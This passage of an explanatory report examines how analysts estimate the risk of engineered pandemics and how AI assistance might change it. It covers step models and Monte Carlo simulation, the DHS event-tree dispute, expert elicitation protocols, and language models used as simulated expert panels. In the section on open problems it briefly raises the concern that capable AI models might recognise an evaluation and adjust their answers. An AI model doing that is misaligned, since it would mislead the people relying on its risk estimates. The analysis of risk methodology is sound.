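| Chance that an attack causes an epidemic | 20% | 10% to 40% |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 0.02% to 1.4% |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 146 to 35,000 |

An annual chance of 0.15% means one epidemic about every 670 years on average, if the chance stays the same. The 2,000 expected deaths a year, like Klotz's 14, come from a small chance of a very large death toll.

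The table gives 0.15%, although 1% × 20% is 0.2%. The difference arises because Righetti combined the ranges using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer drew a random value for each factor from its range, multiplied the values and recorded the answer. It did this 100,000 times. The median answer became the central estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles, which enclose 90% of the answers, became the ends of the credible interval.

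Simulation helps because people usually find it easier to give a range for each factor than to work out the combined range. It also accounts for errors that partly cancel. Suppose an estimator thinks each of four independent factors could be up to three times too high or too low. If all four were wrong in the same direction, the product would be off by a factor of 3^4, or 81. That is unlikely, and for typical skewed ranges the product's 90% interval extends only a factor of 3^√4, or 9, in each direction.

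Multiplying the medians of several quantities does not generally give the median of their product. If two independent quantities are each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9, both have a median of 2, and multiplying the medians gives 4. The nine equally likely products are 1, 2, 2, 4, 9, 9, 18, 18 and 81, so their median is 9. If the possible values are 1, 8 and 9 instead, multiplying the medians gives 64, which is too high, because the median of the products is again 9. For independent quantities, multiplying the averages does give the average of the product. In the first example, each quantity averages 4 and the products average 16.

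Medians do multiply exactly, however, when the quantities are independent and log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The log-normal distribution is a common choice for skewed quantities. If the chance of an attack and the chance of spread were independent and log-normal, the median chance of an epidemic would be the product of their medians.

The chance of an attack is the total for three groups. Righetti's median annual chances are 0.35% for people with doctorates, 0.1% for graduates and 0.05% for others. These add up to 0.5%, but the combined figure is 1%, because the median of a total of skewed quantities differs from the sum of their medians. In many runs of a simulation, at least one group's value is unusually high and raises the total. Treating the three published ranges as independent and log-normal gives a median total of about 0.9%, which rounds to 1%.

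Rounding probably explains most of the remaining difference. Multiplying 0.9% by 20% gives 0.18%, and multiplying it by the unrounded 16% gives 0.14%. The reported 0.15% lies between the two.

The figure for deaths has a similar problem. Righetti assumed that an epidemic would cause 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Multiplying 2.5 million by 0.15% gives 3,750 deaths a year instead of 2,000. But a log-normal distribution with that range has a median of one million. Its average is close to 2.5 million, and multiplying a median by an average gives neither the median nor the average of the result.

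The figure of 2,000 deaths a year is the median of the simulated answers, but comparing the risk with other causes of death requires an average over all outcomes. If the answers are roughly log-normal, their average is about four times higher, at around 8,000 deaths a year. Likewise, the average for the annual chance of an epidemic would be about 0.35%, compared with a median of 0.15%. Someone who fully accepted the model's ranges and had to bet on an epidemic next year should use a probability nearer the average, because it takes into account the small chance that the risk is above 1%.

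### What changes with AI assistance

Righetti built the model to work out what tests of AI systems imply about the danger to society. In the main scenario, one test shows that AI raises the share of science graduates who can complete the relevant laboratory work by ten percentage points, and in another, a panel of security specialists rates the attack plans that graduates produce with AI as satisfactory. The scenario leaves out any safeguards that a company or government might add.

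In this scenario, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The risk grows less than the number of capable people because most of the newly capable people belong to groups with low estimated intent.

The test results account for only part of this increase. Righetti also assumed that AI would double the laboratory success of people with doctorates, and that graduates and others would be twice as likely to try once they knew success had become easier. Both are plausible, but a laboratory trial of graduates would not test either.

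Raising both intent and ability increases expected deaths far more than raising either alone. When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. Raising only their intent, to one attempt per million people, left the total below 33,000. With both changes, the total passed 100,000. An analyst who updates only one factor after a test could therefore miss most of the increase in risk, but raising every factor without evidence could just as easily overstate it.

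### When one success makes the next more likely

Multiplying the steps' separate chances treats them as independent, the mistake Fouchier made with his precautions. In practice, people who succeed at something difficult tend to be more able or more determined than those who fail, so they are also more likely to succeed at the next thing. The correct second factor is the chance of success given success so far:

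P(both steps) = P(first) × P(second | first)

Suppose half of all attackers have no chance of completing any step and the other half have a 40% chance at each step. The average chance at the first step is 20%. An analyst who uses 20% for each of five steps gets 0.2^5, or 0.03%. The correct figure is half of 0.4^5, or 0.5%, which is 16 times higher. The error doubles with each additional step, so a model with many steps can make an attack look much harder than it is.

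Righetti made the same point about a rough check that treated laboratory work like surgery. With 14 difficult steps and a 3% chance of error at each, the chance of completing them all is 0.97^14, or 65%. But a surgeon who has already succeeded ten times is probably better than average, so the true figure should be higher. Reviewers of an early draft raised this problem for the link between laboratory and operational success. Righetti responded by using judgement to increase the operational figures instead of adding a formal correlation. This kept the model simple but made the size of the adjustment hard to check.

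Errors in the estimates can be linked too. If specialists are wrong about how rare the desire to cause an epidemic is, they are probably wrong in the same direction for all three groups. If the three groups' figures always rose and fell together, their medians would add up to 0.5%, half of the reported 1%. The reported total therefore appears to come from drawing each group's values separately, which doubles the central estimate.

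### What the credible interval leaves out

Righetti's simulation excludes states, larger groups and people who get hold of a pathogen without making it. Its baseline also leaves out undiscovered viruses. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because AI could change their abilities the most, not because they account for most of today's danger. States are few, but they have far better resources, and the made-up example of strong and weak attackers shows how much that can matter.

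For these reasons, Righetti suggests that the estimates might be a lower bound on the total biological risk from future AI systems. That follows only if they don't overstate the risk from lone attackers. If that risk were actually 0.01% a year, adding the missing routes might still leave the total below 0.15%.

The credible interval also doesn't cover mistakes in the model's structure. It shows how uncertain the answer would be if the six factors were the right ones and the author's ranges were well judged. Ord and colleagues questioned very low estimates because the argument behind them may itself be flawed, and the same concern applies here. Figures such as 981,000 people or 146 deaths are also more precise than any of the inputs. "About a million" and "between a hundred and several tens of thousands" would be just as informative.

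### What the reviewers thought

Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to go through the model in March and April 2025. They included Casagrande, who had led Gryphon's assessment of research on enhanced viruses. The reviewers gave a range for each factor, saw the result their ranges implied, and could override it with their own judgement. They also saw a summary of one another's answers and could revise theirs.

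| Source of estimate | Annual chance of an epidemic, baseline | With AI assistance | Expected deaths a year, baseline | With AI assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% [0.02–1.4%] | 1.0% [0.15–13%] | 2,000 [146–35,000] | 14,000 [1,200–305,000] |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% [0.01–1%] | 0.6% [0.1–3.3%] | 2,000 [100–68,000] | 8,000 [550–250,000] |
| The six experts | 0.2% [0.01–1%] | 0.6% [0.08–4.3%] | 5,000 [58–237,000] | 7,000 [500–550,000] |

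The group medians are close to Righetti's estimates but only weakly support them. The reviewers had read a draft containing those estimates and the reasons for them, which may have drawn their answers towards Righetti's. There were also only 11 reviewers, and some disagreed so strongly that their 90% intervals for the same factor did not overlap. When two intervals don't overlap, at least one of the reviewers has misjudged how uncertain the question is, which the median does not show.

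Another limit of medians is that the experts' row might not match what any one expert believes, because each figure is the middle answer to a separate question. With AI assistance, the experts' median chance of an epidemic triples, but their median for expected deaths rises by only 40%.

Even so, reviewers who could have rejected the model's results mostly stayed close to them. The exercise also showed where people disagreed. For example, the median superforecaster's estimate of intent among graduates was about three times higher than Righetti's. A critic can enter a different figure for intent in the public version of the model and see how the result changes, which is much harder to do with an expert's overall impression.

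### The US government's event tree

Scientists had already criticised a much larger step model, the first assessment of biological threats by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). A 2004 presidential directive required the department to assess these threats every two years, and it completed the first assessment in 2006. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, describe it as a set of linked computer models covering 28 biological agents. Only one agent was engineered, and according to the department only six were contagious, so the results are of little use for estimating the risk of engineered pandemics, but the argument about the method applies to any step model.

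The Department of Homeland Security borrowed its method from nuclear safety, where engineers use event trees to study accidents. An event tree starts with one event and branches at each stage into the possible next events. Each branch has a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that sequence. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* describes a tree with 17 stages and almost 193,000 possible sequences for a single biological agent. Some stages represented choices by attackers and others represented actions by defenders, but the analysts assigned probabilities to all of them, as they would to a mechanical failure.

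The main output was a ranking of the agents by expected deaths. The department divided every result by the total, so the risks of all the agents added up to one. An agent with a score of 0.2 accounted for a fifth of the risk, but readers could not tell whether this meant two deaths a year or 2,000. Such a ranking can help divide a fixed budget among threats, but it cannot show how large the budget should be or whether the money would save more lives elsewhere.

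The department asked the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academies, to review the work. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical mistakes, needlessly complicated probability models and more detail than the data could support. In the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the reviewers called the precision of the department's disease models "illusory". They advised against basing decisions on the assessment until the department corrected the faults.

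The reviewers' most important criticism was that the model took experts' judgements of what attackers would do as an input. Strengthening a pipe does not make the valve next to it fail more often, but a terrorist who sees one target protected may choose another. The reviewers therefore wanted the model to calculate an attacker's choices from the defences in place.

Parnell and colleagues, who had all served on the review committee, illustrated this with the attacks of September 2001. Experts using an event tree beforehand would have assigned small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center and to the use of planes as weapons. Multiplying those probabilities would have made the risk look insignificant.

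This argument is only partly convincing, because an event tree adds up all the plots it contains, and many unlikely plots can still make a large total. The example does show that ranking individual plots can mislead, and that the total omits any plot nobody thought of. The more serious weakness is that the tree's probabilities stay fixed when the defences change.

### Defending one option and attracting attacks on another

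Suppose an attacker can choose between two options, A and B. With no defences, an attempt at A would kill 100 people on average and an attempt at B would kill 80. Experts expect 70% of attackers to choose A and 30% to choose B. The defender can spend the whole budget on A and cut its average toll to 20, spend it all on B and cut its toll to 20, or split it equally and cut the toll of A to 60 and of B to 50.

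| Defence | Deaths if the attacker chooses A | Deaths if the attacker chooses B | Average with fixed choices (70% A, 30% B) | Deaths if the attacker picks the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 94 | 100 |
| All on A | 20 | 80 | 38 | 80 |
| All on B | 100 | 20 | 76 | 100 |
| Half on each | 60 | 50 | 57 | 60 |

If the attacker's choices are assumed to be fixed, spending everything on A looks best because it appears to cut deaths by 60%, from 94 to 38. But an attacker who notices the defence will switch to B and kill 80. Splitting the money works better against such an attacker, because neither option then kills more than 60. The two models therefore lead to different policies, even though they use the same estimates of damage.

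The committee's proposals formalise the last column. In a decision tree, the analyst replaces the probabilities at each of the attacker's choices with a rule that picks whichever branch does the most damage. A second proposal adds the defender's decisions before and after the attack:

min over *d* of [ max over *a* of ( damage(*d*, *a*) − mitigation(*d*, *a*) ) ]

The defender first chooses a set of defences *d*. The attacker sees them and chooses the attack *a* that will do the most harm. The defender then reduces the damage with whatever the earlier spending made available, such as a vaccine stockpile. The best *d* is the one whose worst case does the least harm. A third proposal used game theory, with random variation in the consequences. According to an appendix from the National Academies, the department's model is meant to describe what might happen, while the alternative is meant to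 help decide what to buy.

The committee also suggested red teaming, in which people play the attackers and try to beat the defence. Red teaming is a fairly cheap way to find choices that analysts have overlooked. It reveals weaknesses but does not by itself show which defence is worth the money.

### The department's answer

DHS (2008) responded at length to a draft of the review, denying that its model ignored intelligent attackers. It said the probabilities already reflected deliberate choices, because the intelligence analysts who supplied them had considered terrorists' aims and habits. This reply is fair but incomplete. An expert who says that 70% of attackers would choose A may well have thought about why, but the 70% applies to the defences the expert had in mind and has to be estimated again when those defences change.

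The department's stronger objection was that the alternatives assumed attackers knew too much. Even the US government, after years of modelling, could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack. Terrorists were unlikely to do better, and their aims were often more complicated than killing as many people as possible. A model in which they always make the most damaging choice is a form of worst-case planning. To avoid this, analysts would need to know what attackers *believe* each choice would achieve, and DHS said no such data existed.

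The example of A and B shows how much this matters. Suppose that some attackers see the defences and choose the more damaging option, while the rest stick to the experts' 70% and 30%. If a fraction *s* of them adapts, expected deaths per attack are:

all on A: 38 + 42*s*

half on each: 57 + 3*s*

The two are equal when *s*, the fraction of attackers who adapt, is about 0.49. The defender should spend everything on A if *s* is lower and split the money if it is higher. Neither side in the dispute had an estimate of *s*, but the decision may be easier than it looks. Compared with spending everything on A, splitting the money saves 20 lives per attack if everyone adapts and loses 19 if nobody does.

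Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt asked seven specialists in risk analysis about event trees, for a note that the Department of Homeland Security commissioned and attached to its reply (DHS 2008). Five agreed that event trees were useful for terrorism, and the other two wanted to add other methods while keeping probabilities. The specialists were judging event trees in general and may not have known the department's 2006 assessment, so their answers support the basic method but do not show that the department had used it well.

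Ezell and von Winterfeldt also said that analysts must reassess the probabilities whenever new defences are introduced. The two sides disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both accepted that attackers respond to defences and thought that using more than one model would help. They differed over whether an event tree with revised probabilities was good enough, and whether the 2006 results should be used at all in the meantime.

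DHS admitted one of the claimed mathematical mistakes, in a formula for repeated attacks. It said the mistake changed the absolute risk by a factor of two at most and cancelled out in the rankings. It also complained that the committee had examined a disease model planned for 2008 instead of the one used in 2006. Outsiders could not easily settle such points because the assessment was classified. The department said even the committee's peer reviewers had not been able to read it.

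DHS had asked experts for a range of values for each probability, but the committee thought single values would be enough. According to DHS, the committee argued that replacing each range with its average would not change the analysis. That is true for average risk when the inputs are independent, because the average of their product then equals the product of their averages. But DHS was also right that dropping the ranges would hide the uncertainty, and leaders might then treat a ranking from 1 to 28 as firm when many of the places were nearly tied.

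*An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes a later method, adversarial risk analysis, as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis. Standard game theory usually assumes that both sides know the rules and each other's aims. Adversarial risk analysis drops that assumption. The defender assigns probabilities to what the attacker wants and believes, and uses them to work out the attacker's likely choice. This answers the department's complaint about all-knowing attackers, but the probabilities still have to come from someone's judgement.

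The same difficulty arises when planners use Righetti's model to estimate the benefit of a safeguard. Its figures for intent and success are for attackers facing the defences of 2025. If a new safeguard halved the chance of success at one step, the model's estimate of the number of epidemics would also halve. But some attackers might find a route that avoids that step, which would make the benefit smaller. Others might give up, which would make it larger. Still others might turn to a weapon that does not spread, which could still kill people but would lower the chance of an engineered pandemic. Whether switching defeats a safeguard therefore depends on what attackers would switch to, which the six factors do not cover.

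## How expert judgements are gathered and combined

Step models always need some numbers that nobody has measured, and experts usually supply them. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts and combining them. It helps panel members answer the same question, makes it harder for one senior person to decide the result, and leaves a record of who disagreed and why, but it cannot make up for missing data.

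### From a question to a set of estimates

Organisers first define the event. A question about "an engineered pandemic" needs a time period, a minimum death toll and a rule about whether accidents count. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend having at least two specialists check the draft questions for ambiguity.

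In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had AI language models play panels of experts on cybercrime. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim would pay a ransom, and a payment of $550,000 from those who paid. The researchers wanted an estimate of the payment alone, but the question was ambiguous, and four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. Stating explicitly that the estimate was for victims who paid removed most of the gap between the simulated panels and a human one. A panel on biological attacks could easily make the same mistake. "The chance that an attack causes an epidemic" might mean the chance once an attack has happened, which Righetti put at 20%, or the annual chance that an attack happens and causes an epidemic, which is 0.15% in the same model.

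Hemming and colleagues aim for a panel of 10 to 20 people, since groups gain little accuracy beyond six to twelve. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) write in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that neither credentials nor peer recommendations predict who will give good estimates, so organisers should look for people with varied knowledge and backgrounds.

Variety matters because experts who rely on the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* experts have errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent experts:

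*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between experts' errors is ρ = 0.5, ten experts provide as much information as 1.8 independent experts, and a panel of any size provides no more than two would. Specialists in biological attacks study the same few cases, so a correlation that high is plausible.

Experts also need background evidence, but any number in a briefing can become an anchor, a figure that people stay close to even when it is irrelevant. Hemming and colleagues therefore withhold the briefing until experts have made their first estimates. The research organisation SaferAI instead shows its experts base rates and past incidents at the start, because their task is to judge how far AI would change an existing risk (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). That is reasonable, but any error in the starting figure can carry over into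 every answer.

SaferAI ran a small test of this danger. Before sending twelve probabilities to a cybersecurity specialist for review, the researchers falsified three of them, along with the supporting reasoning. The specialist objected to all three. But this was one reviewer in a field with plenty of data, so the result is weak reassurance about biology, where a false figure would be harder to spot.

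Each expert then answers privately. For a quantity, Hemming and colleagues ask for the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how sure the expert is that the truth lies in the range. They ask for the extremes first so that the best guess does not become an anchor. Because one person may give a 60% range and another a 95% range, the analyst stretches or shrinks them all to a common level. With best guess *B*, lowest value *L*, highest value *U*, stated confidence *C* and common level *S*, the new limits are:

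lower = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

upper = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

Suppose an expert guesses that an epidemic would kill one million people, gives a range of 100,000 to five million, and is 60% sure that the range contains the true number. Converting this to a 90% range multiplies each limit's distance from the best guess by 1.5. The upper limit becomes seven million and the lower limit becomes minus 350,000, which the analyst has to replace with zero. The same adjustment on a logarithmic scale gives 32,000 to 11 million, which makes more sense for a quantity that could vary a thousandfold. Hemming and colleagues use the simpler, non-logarithmic version to compare ranges during discussion, and experts can correct the adjusted ranges afterwards.

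After the first round, the experts see one another's answers under code names, discuss their reasons, and answer again privately. In one exercise, a group estimated the density of starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one person answered 0.5 or less, and the remaining answer raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their estimates and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. The discussion helped, but using the median of the first answers, which could not have been above 0.5, would have avoided most of the error without it.

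### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts independently give estimates and written reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds until the answers stabilise. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with an eminent colleague. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round study usually takes three to four months.

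IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a modified Delphi method with two rounds of estimates and a discussion in between. The facilitator uses the discussion to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. The experts don't have to agree, because the analyst combines their final answers mathematically. Experts disagree widely on this subject, so pressure to converge could produce a narrow range that few of them believe.

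Roger Cooke's classical model adds a test. Besides the real questions, experts answer seed questions, to which the analysts know the answers and the experts do not. For each one, the expert gives three values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four bands. Over 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value below the range, nine in each of the two middle bands, and one above the range. Analysts measure the mismatch as

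2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of seed questions, *p*ᵢ is the expected share of true values in each band and *s*ᵢ is the actual share. The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large through bad luck.

| Expert | True values in the four bands, out of 20 | True values outside the 90% range | Calibration score |
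|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Slightly overconfident | 3, 8, 7, 2 | 5 | 0.27 |
| Very overconfident | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 0.00014 |

Analysts multiply each expert's calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and the product sets the expert's weight in the combined estimate. The second score prevents experts from earning a high weight by always giving very wide ranges. The slightly overconfident expert's calibration score is about 1,900 times that of the very overconfident expert, who would therefore have almost no influence.

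The evidence for these methods is uneven. Hemming and colleagues report that IDEA was tested in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. The results supported using varied groups and discussion, and showed that past performance on similar questions identifies the most useful experts, which is the idea behind Cooke's weights. However, those forecasts were about geopolitics and had outcomes to score. Cooke's model can be tested within each study, because analysts can use some seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Delphi has been used the longest, but agreement at the end of a study is not evidence of accuracy, since people may move towards the average. Hanea and colleagues knew of no experiment large enough to show whether IDEA, Cooke's model or another leading protocol works best.

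Cooke's approach would be attractive here if good seed questions existed. A seed question must test the same skill as the real question. Analysts can test ice-sheet specialists on measurements of ice, but nobody has measurements of engineered attacks. Analysts could ask about the size of natural outbreaks or the number of laboratory infections, but experts who answered those questions well might still not know how many people want to start an epidemic, which is the most uncertain factor in Righetti's model.

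Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that cybersecurity specialists can correct a wrong estimate against records of breaches and attacks, but a panel on biological attacks has no such records.

### How the combining rule changes the result

Suppose five experts put the annual probability of an event at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The mean is 1.26%, the median is 0.3%, and the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of their product, is 0.11%. If the event would kill ten million people, the same five judgements give about 126,000 expected deaths a year using the mean, 30,000 using the median and 11,000 using the geometric mean.

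| Rule | Original answers | Highest answer rises from 5% to 20% | Lowest answer falls from 0.001% to 0.00001% | Middle answer falls from 0.3% to 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.26% | 4.26% | 1.26% | 1.21% |
| Median | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| Geometric mean | 0.11% | 0.14% | 0.04% | 0.06% |

The mean is the right answer for someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. There is then a one-in-five chance that the risk is 5%, which alone adds 1 percentage point to the mean. Means for mutually exclusive events also add up correctly, unlike the medians in Righetti's model. The weakness of the mean is that one careless or alarmist answer can determine most of it. Here the highest estimate accounts for 79% of the mean.

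The median suits a panel that may contain mistakes or wild answers, because changing an extreme answer does not move it. But the median does not reflect how far away the extremes are, and it can shift sharply when few answers lie near the middle. In the table, it falls by a factor of 15 when one expert changes their answer.

The case for the geometric mean is that people's errors in estimating small probabilities seem to be proportional. If the experts are all judging the same true value, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, those errors cancel when the logarithms of the answers are averaged, which is what the geometric mean does. However, a very low answer has great influence on the geometric mean, and a single zero makes it zero. Some analysts instead take the geometric mean of the odds, so that the probabilities of the event happening and not happening still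 add up to one, but this makes almost no difference with these five answers.

The mean is the natural choice for a planner calculating expected deaths if the high answers are backed by reasons that held up in discussion. If nobody can defend those answers, the median is safer. Publishing every answer lets readers calculate either one.

Combining ranges raises a similar problem. Most users of IDEA average the experts' lower limits and their upper limits separately. If one expert's 90% range is 0.01% to 0.1% and another's is 1% to 10%, this gives a range of about 0.5% to 5%, which excludes everything the first expert thought likely. Averaging the two probability distributions instead gives a range that includes most of both experts' ranges. Hemming and colleagues cite research on 73 elicitation studies in which averaging the limits performed worse than averaging fitted distributions. They still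 recommend averaging the limits because it is quick and participants understand it, but those are weak reasons when the experts' estimates differ a hundredfold.

The result of a step model also depends on when the analyst combines the experts' answers. Suppose one expert expects 100 attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and another expects one attempt with a 10% chance. Both expect 0.1 successes a year. If the analyst averages each factor first, the model has 50.5 attempts, each with a 5.05% chance of success. That gives about 2.6 successes a year, about 25 times either expert's estimate. The analyst can avoid this by calculating each expert's final result before combining them.

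### Errors that remain

People tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Hemming and colleagues report that asking people to state their own confidence reduces this tendency but does not eliminate it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether each of nine cybersecurity experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as they should if they respected their colleagues' judgement. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some experts were evidently much more willing than others to consider that they might be wrong.

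Very small probabilities are even harder to estimate. Few people have experience that helps them tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000, and feedback comes too slowly to teach them. Rounding can also greatly change the combined estimate. If the two lowest experts in the example thought in whole percentages and answered 1%, the geometric mean would rise tenfold, from 0.11% to 1.1%, and the median would rise from 0.3% to 1%.

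Organisers can help experts by asking for frequencies, such as how many of 10,000 similar years would contain an attack. They can also break the event into steps with chances between 10% and 90%, which are easier to picture. They then have to account for how the chance of each step depends on the others.

No protocol can recover the opinions of people who never joined the panel. Suppose that, out of 100 specialists, 80 would put a risk at 0.01% and 20 would put it at 1%. If 15% of the first group and 60% of the second agree to take part, the panel has 12 people from each. Its mean estimate is 0.5%, compared with 0.2% for all 100 specialists. Adding one more participant from the second group raises the panel's median to 1%, a hundred times the median for all the specialists. A panel can also underestimate the risk if worried experts stay silent because their evidence is classified. Murray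 and colleagues invited 43 specialists to their cyber study and got nine. Dropouts make the panel more selective still, because IDEA's final estimate excludes anyone who leaves after the first round.

### Elicitation for AI risk models

Since 2025, researchers have used these protocols to estimate how AI could change the risk of deliberate attacks, mostly in cybersecurity. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) applied IDEA to one step of a cyberattack. Experts saw the hardest task that an imagined AI system could solve in a standard test, then estimated a criminal group's chance of completing the step with that system's help. The researchers repeated this with harder tasks to link test scores to risk. According to Lorenz and Fritz, the estimates of the study's two panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. The range of answers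 within one panel may therefore understate how much the result depends on who took part.

Murray and colleagues' later cyber study extended the approach to a full model. Each expert made 50 estimates, gave a range and a reason for each, and discussed them in a workshop run by superforecasters. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The analysts combined the answers by drawing all the factors in each simulated run from one expert, which avoids the error of averaging factors separately.

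Expert elicitation is less developed for biological risks. Anterola and colleagues found no published biological elicitation that meets all four of their criteria, which are that it covers the whole sequence of an attack, estimates each step, starts from an explicit baseline and is accepted across AI companies. A consortium working for the EU is trying to produce one, with SaferAI leading the risk modelling. SaferAI warns in its methodology paper that few people may know both biology and AI well. It also warns that its method probably underestimates heavy-tailed risks, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about an average and not the full spread of outcomes.

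### Language models as simulated experts

Because human panels are expensive, researchers have tried replacing them with language models. In SaferAI's version, analysts have one model answer as five specialists, each with an invented career and outlook, and average the answers. Murray and colleagues compared the results with those of their nine human experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as theirs. The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another, and they sometimes assigned a lower risk to a more capable AI system, which is inconsistent with the rules of the exercise.

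Lorenz and Fritz used language models for every role in the Delphi process, including the facilitator. To test accuracy, they hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks and asked the panel to estimate it from the others' results. Two leading models of 2025 were off by about five percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for using the average of the other results. But the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

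This is good evidence that language models can estimate ordinary success rates, but not that they can estimate the probability of rare events, because an error of five percentage points would make an estimate of 0.3% worthless. Most of the accuracy also came from knowing which AI agents were involved, and no comparable information exists for an unprecedented attack. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and the tests, the estimates on two of the three tests were no better than noise.

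The opinions of five simulated specialists are also far from independent. In one comparison, estimates from different specialists played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, but only 0.5 after the simulated facilitator's feedback. When different models played the same specialist, their estimates still differed by 4.4 points. If the simulated experts' errors had a correlation of 0.9, five of them would provide as much information as 1.1 independent experts. Lorenz and Fritz therefore treat first-round disagreement and disagreement between models as better signs of uncertainty than the final range.

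Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report further doubts about risk estimates from language models, based on a workshop of 22 experts and their own analysis. A language model's estimates reflect its training data, so they may repeat common opinions instead of adding a new one. Using AI systems to judge the danger of AI systems is also circular, which is a particular concern if more capable models can recognise an evaluation and adjust their answers. Officials may distrust such estimates even when they are accurate.

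Simulated panels are, however, quick to repeat. Lorenz and Fritz reran a 2019 expert study of sea-level rise with later observations, and one model's central estimates fell by 11% to 28%. They also found the ambiguity in the ransom question by reading the models' reasoning. Organisers of a biological elicitation could likewise use a simulated panel to find badly worded questions before asking people to spend weeks answering them.

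## What the expert surveys found

The best-known survey figures on biological attacks mostly come from looser procedures than Cooke's model or IDEA. In the two earliest polls, the organisers asked a list of questions and reported the median answers. Later organisers added discussion, written reasons and superforecasters, though not for every question.

### Two early polls

Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questionnaires to 132 security experts in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied. He asked them to estimate the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" within five years and within ten, but did not define "numerous" (Lugar, 2005, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*).

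The 83 five-year answers had a median of 10% and a mean of 19.7%. Three people answered zero, and three gave more than 75%. Over ten years the median was 20% and the mean 32.6%, with three people below 4% and four at 97% or more. Although individual answers varied widely, the two medians are consistent, because a constant 10% risk every five years gives 19% over ten.

Lugar also asked about nuclear, chemical and radiological attacks. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reconstructed the answers from the published charts and found that the type of weapon and the length of the forecast explained only 8% of the variation. It could not explain the rest because Lugar had not collected the experts' reasoning. About 12% of answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each neighbouring band, which suggests that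 many experts answered 50%. Some of them may have meant that they had no idea.

Lugar chose people whose opinions he respected. He listed their experience as non-proliferation, diplomacy, military affairs, arms inspection and intelligence, but did not include biology. One participant was Sam Nunn, who had played the president in Dark Winter and had founded a programme with Lugar to secure Soviet weapons. When Lugar asked what the world's top priority should be, 27 of the 85 named that programme or one of its aims. He had tried to recruit from both left and right, but a panel in which so many people shared his priorities may also have shared his sense of danger.

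Booker and colleagues wrote in 2024 that none of the four kinds of attack had happened since the survey, and they judged the experts' predictions poor. That judgement is too harsh for the biological question. If the mean estimate of 19.7% had been exactly right, there would still have been an 80% chance of no attack in five years. If the same risk had applied to each five-year period, the chance of no attack in twenty years would have been 42%, or 66% at the median estimate of 10%. At a risk of 1% every five years, it would have been 96%. Twenty years without an attack therefore favour the 1% estimate over the median by only about 1.5 to 1. The record does count heavily against the four people who were almost certain of an attack within ten years.

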